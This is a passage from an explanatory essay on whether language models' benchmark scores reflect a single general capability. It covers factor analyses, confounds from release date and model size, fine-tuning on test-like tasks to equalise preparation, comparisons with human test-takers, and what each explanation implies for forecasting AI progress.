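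Krakauer also looks for specialisation that the first component doesn't capture. After removing that component from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. However, removing the component produces most of this pattern by itself. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights on the component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. If those remaining scores vary equally across benchmarks, that alone gives an average correlation of −0.25.

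The remaining correlations still linked MATH with the science test GPQA Diamond (+0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (+0.53). This could mean that hard reasoning and routine problem-solving are partly separate abilities, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

Burnham suggests that a better test would be to find an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and see whether its scores follow the general dimension. But developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that people pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which may bias the choice of benchmarks.

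### Release date and model size

Epoch AI analyzed 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. One underlying ability could explain the small difference, but so could a shared trend over time. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, and any two scores that improve over the years will correlate, even if neither affects the other.

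Krakauer tested this by subtracting the score expected for each model's release date. Release date accounted for from 47% of the variance in scores (on GSM8K) to 72% (on GPQA Diamond). After the adjustment, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. The trend over time therefore explains part of the first component but not most of it. The adjustment could remove too much if newer models have more general ability, or too little because models released in the same month can differ greatly in size.

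In an Oxford master's thesis on construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure), Kearns examined how much of the agreement between tasks is explained by model size. Across 4,395 public models, scores on 19 BBH tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64. After he subtracted from each model's scores the values predicted by its parameter count, the average was 0.48, so size explains only some of the agreement.

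He then compared ways of extracting factors from the scores. Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, and parameter count explained 47% of its variation. Kearns concludes that this factor is mostly a stand-in for size and proposes a model that includes size explicitly:

capability = w · ln N + a residual

Here N is the number of parameters and w measures how strongly the capability depends on size. Each task score is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of capabilities, with allowances for guessing and for errors specific to the task.

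With this model, the dominant factor split into several. But the same split appeared when Kearns used the S-shaped curve and left size out:

| Curve from capabilities to scores | Size included? | Largest factors' shares of the variance that tasks have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72%, 16% |
| S-shaped | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| S-shaped | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

So changing the curve, rather than including size, seems to have split the dominant factor. The new factors can also correlate with one another, so a general ability could still underlie them.

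On held-out tasks, the model's mean squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an observational scaling law. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Kearns cautions that his model can't establish causes and that developers may release only the language models that did well in their own tests.

Even if the factor correlated perfectly with model size, it could still reflect a general ability, since larger models might score higher because they have more of that ability. The correlation would show only that knowing the factor doesn't improve predictions made from parameter count.

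### Tests that people choose

Factor analysis can find a dimension only if the tests measure it and the models differ on it. If every model in a sample has an ability, or none does, that ability causes no variation in scores. The ADeLe Team, which develops a method for describing what test questions demand, argues that this explains why researchers count different numbers of factors. Samples of models change every few months, and most collections of benchmarks cover only part of what models might do.

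Benchmarks with different names can also test the same abilities. The team rated questions from 14 benchmarks for the abilities they require. It found that nine of them measured none of the abilities they were said to measure. If a history test and a law test both depend mainly on reading long passages, a high correlation between them is weak evidence about knowledge of history or law.

The team instead defines 18 abilities in advance, such as attention and several kinds of knowledge, and measures how well each model copes as the demands on each ability rise. For 15 models, the resulting profiles predicted which questions from unfamiliar tasks a model would answer correctly, with an average AUC of about 0.80. These predictions are useful, but they don't show that models have 18 separate abilities, because a single ability combined with a good estimate of each question's difficulty might predict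 nearly as well.

### Training on the test task

Developers also differ in how much they prepare their models for popular tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing a data mix by its benchmark results. Unlike contamination, these practices don't require training on the test questions themselves.

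They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, some trained before November 2023 and some later. Then they fine-tuned all of them on the same 100,000 or so multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The table gives the newer models' average lead over the older ones at equal pretraining compute.

| Comparison | MMLU (points) | GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
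| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same models after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with fine-tuning over older models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| Both of these groups after further equal fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead disappeared once the older ones had the same preparation. The researchers also created a similar lead by fine-tuning copies of the older models, then removed it by giving the copies and the originals the same further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also shrank the differences between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked much better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models scored at about chance. Afterwards, the scores of all three followed nearly the same trend with compute.

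The newer models had learned, among other things, how to handle multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, they had almost no lead when the test compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer text, but they led by 12 and 11 points respectively when the same questions listed the options for the model to choose from. Skill with this format can therefore make scores correlate across tests of quite different subjects.

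Preparing models for tests can make their scores look more or less one-dimensional. If a developer prepares a model for every popular test, all its scores rise together, which strengthens the first component. Preparing it only for mathematics raises its mathematics scores relative to its others, and that difference may show up as a second component.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

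*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied this idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy on new questions from that benchmark. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A tau of 0.52 means that 76% of pairs are in the same order, and a tau of 0.76 means that 88% are.

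| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two benchmarks (tau) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average agreement between a benchmark and the loss on recent text (tau) | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| First component's share of the variance, all models | 70% | 86% |
| First component's share, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. After fine-tuning, a ranking from one field often agreed with rankings from other fields about as well as with other rankings from the same field.

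The result also connects the two kinds of predictor, loss and benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues measured bits per byte on Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and research papers from 2025, which the models could not have seen in pretraining. For base models, rankings by loss before fine-tuning agreed well with rankings by benchmark score after it (a tau of 0.78). For models already trained to follow instructions, tau was only 0.51, probably because that training raises benchmark scores while making ordinary text harder to predict. The first component also rose with pretraining compute. So for base models, pretraining loss and the main capability dimension largely measure the same thing, which is how much a model can achieve with suitable preparation.

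This somewhat favours the deep explanation. If models had many unrelated abilities, preparing them equally would be less likely to bring their rankings so close together. This result also suggests that much of what looks like a second or third ability comes from unequal preparation.

But the contingent explanation can also account for this result. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and their pretraining compute differed by factors of thousands. A model with far more compute learns more about nearly everything in its training text, even if each piece of knowledge is separate. In the formula above, these differences in compute produce a large spread in g. The 93% share within the Qwen family has the same weakness, because those models range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

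The fine-tuning also produced a separate copy of the model for each benchmark, so the study shows how well a base model can learn 24 tasks separately, rather than how well one finished model will do on all of them, which is what a user wants to know. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got large gains from training on test-like material, which shows that a developer can raise a particular score without much more compute, as the contingent view predicts.

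The choice of tests may also have made separate abilities harder to see. Most were short multiple-choice tests, and none involved long agent tasks. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to help more than a fifth of the models. Separate abilities might be easiest to see on tasks that models find hard to learn from examples.

Later work supports the method more than the idea of a single ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set. This also brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA closer together, but two maths tests should agree under any of the explanations. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, this form of testing gives developers a stable set of strategies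 and ranks their models by latent quality. The proof assumes that such a quality exists, so it isn't evidence for one.

### What happens when people take the tests

Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI but close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The Epoch Capabilities Index can't represent this pattern, because a higher index always means a higher expected score on every benchmark.

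A 2026 version of the index has four axes, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts held-out scores much better than a single index does. It also includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, alongside the models. On the scientific axis, the best models are above every human group. On the puzzle axis, they have probably passed average adults but are still behind experts.

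The number of dimensions, four, isn't firmly established. Only 6% of the possible scores are known, and repeated fits produced the same axes only with the added assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten fits placed some human groups differently. The axis for older tests is especially doubtful, because developers have not run those tests on recent models.

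The comparison does show that a dominant dimension depends on which test-takers are included. Language models learn from similar text and use similar designs, so they tend to do well and badly on the same tasks. People learn in other ways, and including them reveals differences that are hard to see among models alone. Including a new kind of AI system could also reveal such differences.

### When prediction works without a single cause

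A forecaster doesn't need to know why scores rise together, as long as they keep doing so. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, they call the assumption of a single capability "over-simplified", but they still get a plausible ranking of about 200 models from it. If developers keep working on many abilities at once, a model's known scores will remain a good guide to its missing ones, whether or not one ability produces them all.

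In the contingent world, such forecasts would fail when developers change their priorities. Suppose mathematics and coding scores have always risen by the same amount, and both are now 50%. A developer then works only on coding and raises that score to 80%. A forecast based on the old pattern would put mathematics at 80% too, but if the abilities are separate, it could still be at 50%. Forecasts would also be too high for tasks no developer has trained for, such as work with a company's private software, if the known scores came mostly from familiar kinds of test.

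Preparing models for benchmarks can mislead forecasters in a similar way. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but they acknowledge that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks without improving them generally. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all their models equal preparation, the improvement since November 2023 in the best scores for a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size. Part of the efficiency gain may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

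The two worlds also have different implications for future progress. If one ability drives the scores, improving it through work on any task would help with the others. If the abilities are separate, Burnham expects models to keep improving at all of them only while developers can afford to work on each one. If investment fell, developers would have to choose which abilities to work on, and scores that had risen together for years could begin to diverge.
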